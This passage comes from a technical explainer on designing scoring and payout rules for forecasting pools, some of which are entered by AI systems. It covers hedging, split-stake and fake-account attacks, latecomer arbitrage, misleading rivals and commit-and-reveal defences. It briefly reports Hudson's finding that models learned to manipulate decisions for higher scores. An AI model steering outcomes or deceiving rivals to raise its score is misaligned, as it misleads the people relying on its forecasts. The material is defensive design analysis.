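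Most cautious forecasters would choose a report between these two. The table assumes exponential utility, the type of risk aversion that Liu and Saona study. Under exponential utility, a forecaster's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. The table's measure of risk aversion is the sure amount a forecaster would accept instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing.

| Sure amount accepted | Best report at a belief of 75% |
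|---|---|
| $50 (risk-neutral) | 75% |
| $38 | 68% |
| $28 | 64% |
| $14 | 58% |

In a weighted-score pool, the safe report is the stake-weighted average of the others' reports, rather than 50%. In the earlier example, Ann believes 80% and the others' average is 42%. If she reports 42%, she gains 18 cents whether or not the event happens. If she would accept $3.80 instead of a 50% chance of $10, and can guess the others' average, her best report is 71%. Cautious forecasters therefore report closer to the consensus, and the organiser loses some of the independent information it wanted from the pool. With a stake of $1 instead of $10, Ann would report 79%, so small stakes largely solve the problem.

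Other remedies exist, but each has a drawback. An organiser that knows exactly how risk-averse a forecaster is can adjust the payments so that the forecaster's utility, rather than its money, follows a proper score. In a pool, this would require a different adjustment for each participant, and the payments would no longer balance.

If the organiser doesn't know the forecaster's risk aversion, ordinary payments can reveal at most which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion must essentially either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. The rescaled pari-mutuel pool has the same limitation.

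Random payments avoid this limit. Instead of paying the analyst 93.75 or 43.75, the organiser can offer a 93.75% or 43.75% chance of a fixed prize. An honest report then gives the analyst an 81.25% chance of the prize overall, while a report of 50% gives a 75% chance. Anyone who wants the prize should prefer the larger chance, however cautious they are. The lottery that Chen and colleagues designed has the same advantage, because each participant either wins the whole pool or loses its stake. With fixed beliefs and a given stake, a cautious forecaster may refuse to enter that lottery, but one that enters has no reason to distort its report.

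### Prizes for the top score

Many contests rank forecasters by total score and reward only those at the top. This gives each forecaster an incentive to maximise its chance of beating the others, which can require a report very different from its honest forecast.

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, so it estimates its chance of winning at 80%. Real contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, said he modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

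No contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can make honesty strictly best. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a forecaster's report can lead to only four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Many different reports must therefore lead to the same result, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose the honest report over others that lead to the same result.

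Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

In the example, the forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening. By its own estimate, it has a 50.5% chance of winning the lottery if it reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%. Honest reporting is best whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk, and even if it would revise its belief on seeing the rival's report. If there are several events, the organiser can pick one at random and run the lottery on it.

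However, the lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster, because with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among 274 bots, even a perfect one would win less than 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no contest that gives forecasters an incentive to be honest can do better.

Their second design runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, its chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose two forecasters' average Brier scores differ by 0.02. With 400 events, the design would choose the better forecaster about two times in three, and it would need about 6,800 events to be right 95% of the time. Honesty is also guaranteed only if knowing the outcome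 of one event would not help a forecaster predict the others, which is unlikely if, say, several events relate to the same war.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that ordinary rankings can fail to encourage honest reports even when there are many questions, contrary to what contest organisers have often assumed. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and report 50%. However long the contest, the informed forecaster does better by reporting halfway between the truth and 50% than by being nearly honest. For example, it should report 70% for an outcome it knows is 90% likely.

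The informed forecaster gives up some of its average score for a better chance of beating its rival. Suppose it knows that one outcome of each question is 60% likely. If it reports 60%, it beats a rival that reports 50% as long as the likelier outcome occurs in more than 55% of questions. Reporting 55% lowers that threshold to 52.5%. Over 100 questions, this hedge raises its chance of winning from 84.5% to 93.6%. Over 1,000 questions, an honest report would already win more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging gains the forecaster almost nothing. Hedging is still optimal, though, so the organiser would still receive 55% instead of 60%.

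A forecaster that is behind has the opposite incentive. It should exaggerate, because only an unusual run of results can put it ahead.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two rivals stay roughly honest. Each must be unsure what the other will report and have roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. The upper bound on the rivals' dishonesty then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many questions. But a long contest separates forecasters of unequal skill, until one is too far ahead for the result to apply. With several strong rivals, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest. A weighted-score pool doesn't create these incentives by itself, but publishing a ranking of winnings may.

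### Influence on the outcome

Proper scores reward honesty, but they also give higher expected scores when events are more predictable. With a Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecaster expects 0.75 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.91 for one with a 90% chance. A forecaster that can affect the event therefore gains by making it more certain.

Sometimes a forecast alone can change the event, as when a gloomy prediction about a company scares off its investors. Suppose that publishing a report of p makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A report of 50% is then accurate and earns 0.75 on average. A report of 100% raises the true probability to 90% and earns 0.90 on average, and a report of 0% lowers it to 10% and earns the same. The forecaster therefore earns the most by reporting 0% or 100%, even though neither is accurate. Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative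 Binary Prediction* that strictly proper scores don't deter this manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that deters it in a model that includes audits.

Forecasts can also affect events by guiding decisions. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and asks an expert about two plans, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. The manager will choose the plan with the better forecast, and the expert will receive a Brier score for that plan's forecast. If the expert is honest, the manager chooses the first plan and the expert expects a score of 0.75. If the expert says the first plan has a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second and the expert expects 0.81.

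To solve this, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking at least two experts and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable plan raises everybody's score equally, so no expert gains by steering the manager towards it. If the manager also judges each plan by its most favourable forecast, an expert can't block the better plan by talking it down, because a rival can forecast it honestly and gain from the first expert's error. In Hudson's toy experiments, training on this relative score also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

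The proof assumes that every expert knows the true probabilities. Experts with different knowledge would still gain by steering the manager towards plans that their rivals misjudge. When all the experts know the probabilities, each expects to earn zero, so the manager has to pay them separately to take part.

A weighted-score pool also pays for relative accuracy, but it offers no protection against manipulation of the event if rivals don't know that someone can influence it. Ann expects to win $1.38 by honestly reporting 80%. If she can secretly make sure the event happens, she can report 100% and win $2.98. Interfering is worth up to $1.60 to her, and that amount grows with the stakes.

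### Side payments

A forecaster may also profit from the forecast itself, as in the earlier example of Ann's contracts. The table gives the side payment above which a lie becomes profitable for one of five participants with equal stakes.

| Size of the lie | Stakes of $10 each | Stakes of $100 each | Stakes of $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $0.02 | $0.20 | $2 |
| 10 points | $0.08 | $0.80 | $8 |
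| 20 points | $0.32 | $3.20 | $32 |
| 50 points | $2 | $20 | $200 |

Larger stakes make lying more expensive, but they also make risk-averse forecasters shade their reports more. The stakes needed to deter lying may also be very large. Suppose one of the five holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens, and their price follows the published average. A 5-point lie moves the average by one point, which earns that forecaster $100 but costs it only $2 if each forecaster stakes $1,000. Each would have to stake $50,000 for the cost to match the gain, and even then a smaller lie would be profitable.

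## Guarding against split stakes

An operator can enter the same AI system in a pool many times under different names. Most of the cost of a forecast comes from the searches and model calls that produce it, so submitting the finished number again from another account costs almost nothing. In *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022) consider protection against copies especially important for forecasts because data are easy to replicate.

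The organiser can't simply reject entries that look alike, because separate companies in an open pool could run the same public model on different private data. Luo and colleagues ran a similar setup with pools of 4, 8 and 12 copies of one medical model, in which only one copy received the research abstract relevant to each question. A safer defence is a payout rule under which opening extra accounts doesn't increase a participant's earnings.

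### How copies beat the competitive scoring rule

The competitive scoring rule in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* fails this test, as the earlier example with two accounts showed. Suppose a forecaster scores s and its n rivals score r on average. With one account, it earns s − r.

Now let it enter k accounts that all make the same report. Each account competes against n rivals and k − 1 copies of itself, so the average it has to beat is

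[(k − 1) × s + n × r] / (n + k − 1)

Subtracting this from s leaves n(s − r)/(n + k − 1) per account, and the k accounts together earn

(s − r) × kn / (n + k − 1)

With three rivals and three copies, the factor is 1.8. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70% and its rivals all report 40%, it expects to win 16.2 cents instead of 9. Its possible loss also grows from 33 cents to 59.4.

| Rivals | 2 copies | 3 copies | 10 copies | Limit with many copies |
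|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 50 |

The rule gives every account the same stake, so an operator can stake more by opening more accounts. Honest reporting is still best for every copy, but payments depend on the number of accounts as well as on accuracy. This gives rivals a reason to make copies too. If all four operators in the example enter three copies each, everyone's gains and losses are about 2.5 times as large as if they had entered one each.

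### Two standards of split-proofness

*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) defines the strong form of split-proofness for accounts that make the same report. Whatever the outcome, profits must stay the same if participants merge such accounts, create new ones or move stakes between them. The version in Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* also requires everyone else's payoff to stay the same.

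*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, gives the weak form. An operator that splits its stake among several accounts must not expect, by its own beliefs, to earn more than it could with the whole stake in one account. This standard allows splitting to lose money and merging to be profitable. But it also covers accounts that make different reports, which the strong definition leaves out. An organiser should therefore test a payout rule with both identical and different reports.

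### Splitting a stake in a weighted-score pool

A weighted-score pool passes both tests. Suppose an operator divides a stake w into w₁, w₂ and so on, and every account makes the same report and so gets the same score s. The pool's stake-weighted average score A doesn't change, because the same amount of money still backs the same score. The accounts together earn

w₁(s − A) + w₂(s − A) + … = w(s − A)

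which is what one account would have earned. Since A is the same, so are the rivals' payoffs. In the earlier example, Ann stakes $10 on a report of 80% and wins $2.65 if the event happens. With accounts of $4 and $6, she wins $1.06 and $1.59, which again makes $2.65.

If the accounts make different reports, the operator's total payoff is the same as if a single account had received the stake-weighted average of their scores. Under the Brier score, that average is always lower than the score of the average report. The difference is V, the stake-weighted variance of the operator's reports, so spreading them out costs

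w × (1 − w/W) × V

where W is the whole pool. This loss is the same whether or not the event happens. If Ann puts $5 on 90% and $5 on 70%, V is 0.01 and she loses 8.3 cents compared with a single report of 80%. She wins $2.57 instead of $2.65 if the event happens, and loses $3.77 instead of $3.68 if it doesn't. Even a very cautious forecaster therefore has no reason to hedge across accounts, because one account with the average report always pays more.

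### Other payout rules

No-arbitrage mechanisms, which compare each forecaster's score with that of a single combined report from its rivals, can meet the weak standard. Chen, Devanur and colleagues prove this for variants that satisfy three conditions:

- The combined report is a stake-weighted average, either of the reports themselves or of some transformation of them.
- Swapping the names of the two outcomes doesn't change anyone's payoff.
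- The organiser never loses money.

With the Brier score, the ordinary stake-weighted average qualifies. Under that variant, Ann expects to win $1.20 if she uses one account but only $1.09 in total if she splits her stake between two accounts of $5, because each account's benchmark includes the other's report. The strong form therefore fails, and two forecasters who agree would do better by merging their accounts.

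The wider family of no-arbitrage mechanisms also allows a combined report that weights all accounts equally instead of by stake, but Ann could then gain by splitting her stake. If she put $9.99 on an honest 80% and one cent on 0%, the second account would lower her main account's benchmark from 45% to 30% and raise her expected profit from $1.02 to $2.08.

Randomised payouts do not always guard against split stakes. In the lottery that Chen and colleagues designed, accounts that submit the same report have the same combined chance of winning as a single account with their total stake. Their other design pairs participants at random. They state that a split-proof rule remains split-proof after random pairing, but a small weighted-score example contradicts this. Suppose four forecasters stake $1 each, and one outscores each of the others by 0.10. Paired with any rival, it earns 5 cents. If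 it splits its stake between two 50-cent accounts, the organiser must divide five accounts into a pair and a group of three. Averaged over the ten possible divisions, the two accounts together earn 5.9 cents. They earn more because a 50-cent account matched with a $1 rival earns more than half as much as a $1 account would.

Charges can also encourage splitting. If the organiser charges in proportion to the square of the stake, as Luo and colleagues propose, two stakes of $5 incur half the charge of one stake of $10.

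Splitting a bet doesn't change its total return in a plain pari-mutuel pool, because the whole pool and the total staked by the winners stay the same. Ann's $10 bet in the earlier pool returned $20 if the event happened, and two $5 bets would return $10 each. This assumes that both bets back the same outcome and that the pool treats them alike whenever they arrive. Freeman and Pennock prove the strong form for a version in which a software proxy moves each bet to whichever outcome offers the better expected return. Participants can still sometimes gain by misreporting in that version, so a split-proof rule doesn't necessarily reward honesty.

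### Attacks that don't depend on the payout

A split-proof payout only ensures that dividing a given stake among several accounts doesn't increase the winnings. The organiser may still treat each account as a separate person under other rules.

A cap on stakes, for example, restricts only participants who use a single account. If the weighted-score pool limits each account to $10, Ann can open three accounts and stake $30, which raises her expected profit from $1.38 to $3.11.

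Subsidies paid per account are even easier to exploit. If an organiser divides $100 equally among ten accounts, each gets $10. An operator that replaces one of those accounts with ten would hold ten of the nineteen accounts and collect $52.63. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) studies rewards of this kind, where every identity receives the same amount, which depends on the number of identities. To make a second account unprofitable, the reward per account has to fall by at least half whenever another account joins. If a lone participant would receive $100, ten participants could receive at most about 20 cents each, or $1.95 in total.

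Dividing a subsidy in proportion to stake avoids this problem. Raja and colleagues use this approach in a market where a buyer pays for improvements on its own forecast. Forecasters who outscore the buyer share the payment in proportion to stake times score, so splitting a stake among accounts that report the same forecast doesn't change the total they receive. Forecasters also risk their stakes in a weighted-score pool. Lambert and colleagues warn that a scheme in which nobody can lose encourages fake identities.

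Splitting a stake across several accounts can also distort the published forecast. Luo and colleagues classify equal-weight averaging as open to manipulation, and extra accounts make the problem worse. Suppose the organiser publishes the simple average of all reports, and Ann again gains 10 cents for every percentage point it rises. The honest average of 80%, 60% and 30% is 56.7%. Ann keeps $9.90 on her honest report and opens ten one-cent accounts that report 100%. The average rises to 90%, which earns her $3.33. The false reports reduce her expected winnings from the pool by only a third of a cent.

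*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) shows that equal-weight averages resemble a betting market even without payouts. In its model, participants report strategically because each wants the published average to be close to their own belief. The resulting averages match the prices in a pari-mutuel market where all participants have the same amount of money. An extra account there is equivalent to an extra share of the betting money.

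An operator can also manufacture a track record by discarding accounts that do badly. Suppose it knows nothing about ten questions that each have a 50% chance of a yes, and opens 1,024 accounts with one-cent stakes. On the first question, half the accounts report 100% and half report 0%. The operator abandons the half that were wrong, splits the rest the same way on the next question, and continues until one account has ten perfect forecasts. In a large weighted-score pool, this costs about $5 more than honestly reporting 50%. If the organiser gives more weight to forecasters with good records, the surviving account will have a lot of undeserved influence.

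Longer records are harder to fake. Faking a perfect record over twenty questions would take about a million accounts and cost about $5,200. But an operator may not need a perfect record, and a near-perfect one takes fewer accounts.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to protect the published forecast is to weight reports by stake. Ann's ten extra accounts would then raise the average by only 0.03 percentage points. However, weighting by stake gives influence to whoever has the most money. In an example by Raja and colleagues, three forecasters predict a quantity between 0 and 1. When the worst of them raises its stake to the maximum, the combined forecast's score falls from 0.867 to 0.822. The bad forecaster loses more money, but only after the buyer has received the worse forecast.

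A minimum stake makes extra accounts more expensive, but it may have to be high to prevent splitting. With a $1 minimum, Ann could still split her $10 across ten accounts that report 100%, which would raise the simple average to 90.8%. She would give up 33 cents of expected winnings and gain $3.42 from the higher average. The minimum would also exclude forecasters with little money.

A refundable deposit for each account costs an operator only the interest the money would have earned. At 5% annual interest, a $100 deposit held for three months costs $1.25, so it deters only operators who expect to gain less than that from each extra account. A fee that the organiser keeps is a stronger deterrent, but honest participants must pay it too. Ann expects to win $1.38 from the pool, so a fee of $1.50 would keep her out.

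Identity checks deal with the problem most directly. If the organiser knows which accounts belong to the same operator, it can apply caps and subsidies per operator and include losing accounts in the operator's record. But the organiser has to pay for the checks and give up anonymous participants. Determined operators may still evade the checks, for example by registering several companies.

Without such checks, the organiser is unlikely to find the duplicates from account data. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) note that methods for detecting fake identities are hard to validate because researchers rarely know who owns the accounts. Some cryptographic protocols also let people create accounts that outsiders provably can't link. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues show that if splitting accounts can't change a measure of inequality, the measure can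 depend only on total wealth. An organiser therefore can't use such a measure to tell whether the money in a hundred accounts belongs to a hundred forecasters or to one.

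## Fixing the time of entry: sealed reports and late entrants

The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy in a weighted-score pool treats everyone else's reports as fixed. That is reasonable if participants bet simultaneously, as Lambert and colleagues specify in their 2014 paper. If forecasters enter one at a time and can see earlier entries, a late entrant can make money without knowing anything about the event, and an early one can profit by misleading those who follow.

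### How a late entrant locks in a profit

Suppose two forecasters have each staked $1, one on a report of 20% and the other on 80%. A latecomer sees both reports and stakes $1 on 50%. If the event happens, the three Brier scores are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.75, which average 0.69. The latecomer beats the average by 0.06 and earns 6 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the other two scores swap, so the latecomer still earns 6 cents.

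To see why, let m be the stake-weighted average of the others' reports, V their stake-weighted variance, and x the outcome (1 or 0). The others' average squared error is

(x − m)² + V

A latecomer that reports m has a squared error of only (x − m)², so its score is higher than the others' average score by V, whatever the outcome. With a stake of w in a pool that totals W, it earns

w × (1 − w/W) × V

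In the example, V is 0.09 and the stake factor is 2/3, which gives 6 cents. The same formula gives the 18 cents that Ann could secure earlier by reporting 42%.

The latecomer's profit comes from the two forecasters who disagreed. Without the latecomer, the more accurate forecaster would win 30 cents from the other. With the latecomer, the winner gets 27 cents and the loser pays 33. More latecomers, or one with a larger stake, could take up to 18 cents in total, leaving the winner with 21.

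Other reports near the average are also safe. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen and colleagues work out the full range that gives a riskless profit, meaning a gain under at least one outcome and a loss under neither. With the Brier score, it runs from 1 − √((1 − m)² + V) to √(m² + V). A report at the lower end breaks even if the event happens, and one at the upper end breaks even if it doesn't. In the example, the range is 41.7% to 58.3%:

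| Latecomer's report | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 0 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 45% | 2.5 cents | 9.2 cents |
| 50% | 6.0 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 55% | 9.2 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 58.3% | 11.1 cents | 0 cents |
| 70% | 16.7 cents | −10.0 cents |

If the others all agree, V is zero and the range shrinks to a single point where the latecomer earns nothing.

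This is consistent with the honesty theorem, because a latecomer that firmly believes 70% and cares only about its average payoff would expect 8.7 cents from an honest report, which is better than a guaranteed 6 cents. But an operator with no forecast can still collect the 6 cents, using a program that needs no searches or model calls and only reports an average the organiser could have calculated.

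The return per dollar staked is always less than V, which limits the damage. In the pool with Ann, Bob and Cara, V is 0.038. A fourth entrant that staked $60 on the average report, 48.3%, would make $1.14, and no stake would earn it more than $2.28. A return of at most 3.8% is unattractive if the money is tied up for a year, but very attractive if the question closes tonight and resolves in the morning.

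### The no-arbitrage mechanism

The no-arbitrage mechanism that Chen and colleagues propose removes this profit by using a single combined report from a forecaster's rivals as the benchmark, instead of the average of their scores. If the combined report is the stake-weighted average m, a forecaster that reports p receives

w × (1 − w/W) × [s(p, x) − s(m, x)]

where s is the Brier score. The latecomer at 50% now exactly matches its benchmark and earns nothing. Any higher report loses money if the event doesn't happen, and any lower one loses money if it does, so no report gives a riskless profit.

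Honest reporting is still the dominant strategy, because neither the multiplier nor the benchmark depends on the forecaster's own report. A forecaster that believes q expects to earn w × (1 − w/W) × (q − m)², which is never negative. This is less than it would expect in a weighted-score pool, and the difference is exactly the riskless profit that it could have made there by reporting m. The organiser keeps that amount:

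| Forecaster | Average report of rivals | Expected profit, weighted-score | Kept by organiser | Expected profit, no-arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 42.0% | 138.3 cents | 18.0 cents | 120.3 cents |
| Bob | 42.5% | 103.3 cents | 62.5 cents | 40.8 cents |
| Cara | 66.7% | 215.0 cents | 13.3 cents | 201.7 cents |

The organiser makes 93.8 cents on the $60 pool, whether or not the event happens. Bob gives up the most because his rivals, Ann and Cara, disagree the most.

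The organiser can't simply share this surplus among the participants. The surplus depends on how much the reports disagree, so anyone who received part of it could gain by reporting more extreme probabilities. A fixed refund would avoid that problem, but the organiser would lose money whenever the participants agreed.

Chen and colleagues prove that the payoff rule must take a particular form if payoffs vary smoothly with reports, honesty is strictly best, honest forecasters never expect to lose, and riskless profit is impossible. Each payoff must be the difference between the forecaster's score and the score of a benchmark report, multiplied by a positive number. Neither the benchmark nor the multiplier can depend on the forecaster's own report.

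The organiser can still choose the benchmark. With the multiplier above, the organiser never loses money if each benchmark lies within the range of riskless reports. One of the paper's variants gives the organiser no surplus when every forecaster leaned towards the outcome that occurred. For rivals at 60% and 90% with equal stakes, this variant sets the benchmark at 70.8% instead of 75%. If the event happens, a report of 70.8% earns the rivals' average score, so the organiser keeps nothing. If it doesn't happen, the benchmark beats that average by 0.083, and the organiser keeps more than with a benchmark of 75%.

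### The loss of normality

The no-arbitrage mechanism gives up a property called normality. In a normal mechanism, a forecaster's expected payoff falls when a rival switches to the report that the forecaster believes is right. (The definition that Lambert and colleagues used in 2008 is slightly different: if one participant changes its report and expects to earn more as a result, nobody else's expected payoff may rise.)

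Suppose three forecasters with $1 stakes report 10%, 40% and 70%. The one at 40% is honest but earns nothing, because its benchmark, the average of its rivals' reports, is also 40%. If the rival at 10% switches to 40%, the benchmark rises to 55% and the honest forecaster expects to earn 1.5 cents, so it gains when a rival becomes more accurate. In a weighted-score pool, the same switch would halve its expected profit, from 6 cents to 3.

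This gives forecasters some odd incentives. A forecaster that pays for careful research earns nothing if the research confirms its rivals' average. It may also profit by sharing its analysis with a rival.

Chen and colleagues show that an organiser can't avoid this trade-off by choosing a cleverer formula. Riskless profit exists in any normal mechanism whose payoffs vary continuously with reports and in which nobody loses money when everyone agrees. The argument runs as follows:

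1. Suppose a forecaster's rivals disagree with each other. If they all switched to the forecaster's own belief, it wouldn't lose money. By normality, its expected payoff was higher before they switched, so an honest forecaster expects a profit whatever it believes.
2. In particular, a report of 100% makes money if the event happens, and a report of 0% makes money if it doesn't. If either report also makes money under the other outcome, it already gives a riskless profit.
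3. Otherwise, as the report moves from 0% to 100%, the payoff if the event happens starts out below the payoff if it doesn't and ends up above it. At some report in between, the two are equal.
4. A forecaster that believed this report would expect a profit, by the first step. Since its payoff is the same under both outcomes, the profit is certain.

### How an early entrant gains by misleading

Suppose Dana and Eli each stake $10 in a weighted-score pool. Dana enters first, and Eli sees her report before making his own. Dana believes the event has a 70% chance. Eli initially believes it has a 50% chance, and he reports the midpoint between 50% and Dana's report. If she honestly reports 70%, he reports 60%.

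Let p be Dana's report and r Eli's. By her own belief, Dana expects to earn

$5 × [(r − 0.7)² − (p − 0.7)²]

Eli's report is r = 0.5p + 0.25, so the expression in brackets becomes (0.5p − 0.45)² − (p − 0.7)². Its slope is 0.95 − 1.5p, which is zero when p is 0.633, so Dana does best by reporting about 63%. Eli then reports 57%, and Dana's expected profit rises from 5 cents to 6.7 cents. The average of the two reports, which the organiser might publish, falls from 65% to 60%.

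The lie works because a small misreport costs Dana very little, while each point it moves Eli further from 70% increases what she expects to win from him. More generally, suppose Dana believes q, and Eli starts at a and moves a fraction λ of the way towards her report. Her best report is then (q + λa)/(1 + λ). This equals q, her honest belief, if he ignores her, and gets closer to the midpoint between q and a the more closely he follows her.

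Eli may realise what Dana is doing and treat her 63% as a sign that she believes 70%. He then responds more strongly to each change in her report, so her best report falls to 61% and her expected profit to 2.9 cents. If they keep second-guessing each other, her best report approaches 60% and her expected profit approaches zero. She would then do better to let somebody else go first.

Misleading others is even easier if forecasters can revise their reports. Dana could post 30%, wait for Eli to report 40%, and switch to 70% just before the pool closes. If Eli has no time to react, Dana expects to earn 45 cents. An organiser that shows reports before the close should therefore at least make them final.

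The no-arbitrage mechanism gives Dana the same incentive to lie as a weighted-score pool. Eli is her only rival, so the average of her rivals' reports is just Eli's report, and her payoff is the same under both mechanisms.

### Commit and reveal

Sealed entry prevents both kinds of manipulation. Dana's report can't influence Eli's if he doesn't see it, and a latecomer can't tell which report is safe. The pool doesn't have to stay sealed for long if the forecasters are programs. Chen and colleagues give the example of an online advertising exchange where companies would bet, within milliseconds, on how a user will respond to an advert.

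A forecaster might still guess the average. In the example with reports of 20% and 80%, a guess within eight points of 50% would be good enough. An operator could guess it by running the same public models as its rivals. But if those models give similar answers, the safe range is narrow and the profit is small.

The simplest way to seal a pool is for the organiser to collect the reports privately, but participants then have to trust it not to leak or use them. A commit-and-reveal procedure avoids this. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe one for AI systems that forecast questions from the betting site Polymarket:

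1. Before the deadline, each system takes the round number, its predictions and a secret random number, called a salt, and runs them through a hash function. This produces a short code from which nobody can practically recover the inputs. The system publishes only the code.
2. After the deadline, it publishes the predictions and the salt.
3. A program on a public blockchain recalculates the code and accepts the predictions only if the two codes match.

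The salt is necessary because Foresight Arena records probabilities to a hundredth of a percentage point, which allows only 10,001 possible answers to a question. Without a salt, a rival could calculate the code for every possible answer to a one-question round and see which one matched.

The code should also include the forecaster's identity, which the formula in *Foresight Arena* leaves out. Unless the program rejects duplicates, a copycat could submit another forecaster's code as its own, wait for that forecaster to reveal, and then publish the same predictions and salt. In a betting pool, the copycat would take part of a well-informed forecaster's winnings without doing any research.

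Foresight Arena scores forecasts but doesn't collect stakes. A pool that collects stakes must make forecasters commit to them before the deadline, along with their forecasts, or they could decide how much to bet after seeing the other reports. Visible payments would reveal who is confident, so the organiser could require the same deposit from everyone, include each forecaster's actual stake in the sealed commitment, and return the unused part of the deposit later.

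### Missing reveals and leaks

A forecaster that has committed to a report can still refuse to reveal it. If the pool returns the stakes of those who don't reveal, the forecaster can cancel its bet for free. In the original example, Ann wins $2.65 if the event happens and loses $3.68 if it doesn't. If she learns the outcome before the reveal deadline, she can avoid the loss by revealing only if she has won. An operator could also commit to 0% from one account and 100% from another, then reveal only the report that turned out to be correct.

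The remedy is to confiscate the whole stake of anyone who doesn't reveal. A forecaster in a weighted-score pool can never lose more than its stake, so it can't do better by staying silent. The rule is harsh on a system that crashes, though. If Ann crashed, she would forfeit $10, although her honest report of 80% could have lost her at most $6.40. The organiser shouldn't divide the forfeited money among the other participants, because that would reward them for knocking a competitor offline.

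The organiser should also end the reveal period before anyone can know the outcome, which is easier for an election than for an event that could happen at any moment. If there are no stakes to confiscate, the organiser can give a missing forecast the worst possible score. Otherwise, forecasters could keep bad rounds off their records by staying silent.

Sealed reports can also leak. Foresight Arena lets AI systems publish the full reasoning behind their forecasts for later study. If that text appears before the commitment deadline, it reveals the forecast the code was meant to hide. Operators can also share their reports with each other, and a group that does so may be able to coordinate to make a joint riskless profit (coalition arbitrage). The no-arbitrage mechanism doesn't prevent this.

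### News after the deadline

A sealed pool gives forecasters no strategic reason to wait, but waiting still lets them use the latest news. The example forecasting system that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov supply predicts only in the last 600 seconds before the deadline. If most participants do the same, the organiser receives almost nothing until just before the pool closes, and a system that fails has only a few minutes to recover. The forecasts can't take account of information that arrives after the deadline.

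An organiser that needs updates can run a new sealed round every day or every week. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes such a market for wind power. In the paper's example, a session opens at midnight and closes at 10:00, two hours before the client must submit its bids for the next day's electricity. The client pays a fixed fee, which the organiser divides among the forecasters according to their accuracy that day and over the longer term.

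Forecasters who miss a session earn nothing for it and score zero for it in their long-term record. Vitali and Pinson tested the market on ten months of Belgian offshore wind data, with nine forecasting models sharing £100 a day. Under their formula, missing one day would cost a typical model about £11 immediately and roughly £7 more over the following months. This loss is more than the difference between the best-paid and worst-paid models in any month of the test. The market therefore gives forecasters a strong incentive to take part but only a weak one to be more accurate than their rivals.

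The market's combined forecast lost little accuracy when some forecasts were missing. With a quarter missing, its error was within 3% of the error with none missing. With half missing, its error was 3% to 7% higher but still lower than that of the best single model. However, the researchers removed forecasts at random, and accuracy could fall more if real forecasters tend to drop out on the days that are hardest to predict.

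Repeated rounds can also bring back the incentive to mislead. Vitali and Pinson's proof of honesty assumes that each forecaster's report is independent of the others', and that assumption fails if forecasters see one round's reports before reporting in the next.

Suppose Dana and Eli enter two sealed weighted-score rounds on the same question. Eli reports 50% in round one. In round two, he reports the midpoint between 50% and Dana's earlier report, while Dana honestly reports 70%. Her best report in round one depends on how large the stakes will be in round two:

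| Stakes in round two, relative to round one | Dana's best report in round one |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 63% |
| Twice as large | 50% |
| Three times as large | 10% |

With double stakes, Dana hides everything she knows. With triple stakes, she accepts a loss in the first round to mislead Eli. Keeping later stakes small reduces the problem. Hiding each round's reports from the other forecasters until the question is settled removes the problem, but public commit-and-reveal shows the reports to everyone at once. An organiser that wants regular updates for its own use may therefore have to collect them privately and ask the forecasters to trust it.

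### Paying for timely reports

An organiser can pay forecasters to report as soon as they learn something, instead of fixing the time of entry. An ordinary market that uses a scoring rule displays a public probability, and anyone who changes it receives the resulting improvement in the score or pays for any deterioration. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) shows that such a market can reward forecasters for delaying their reports.

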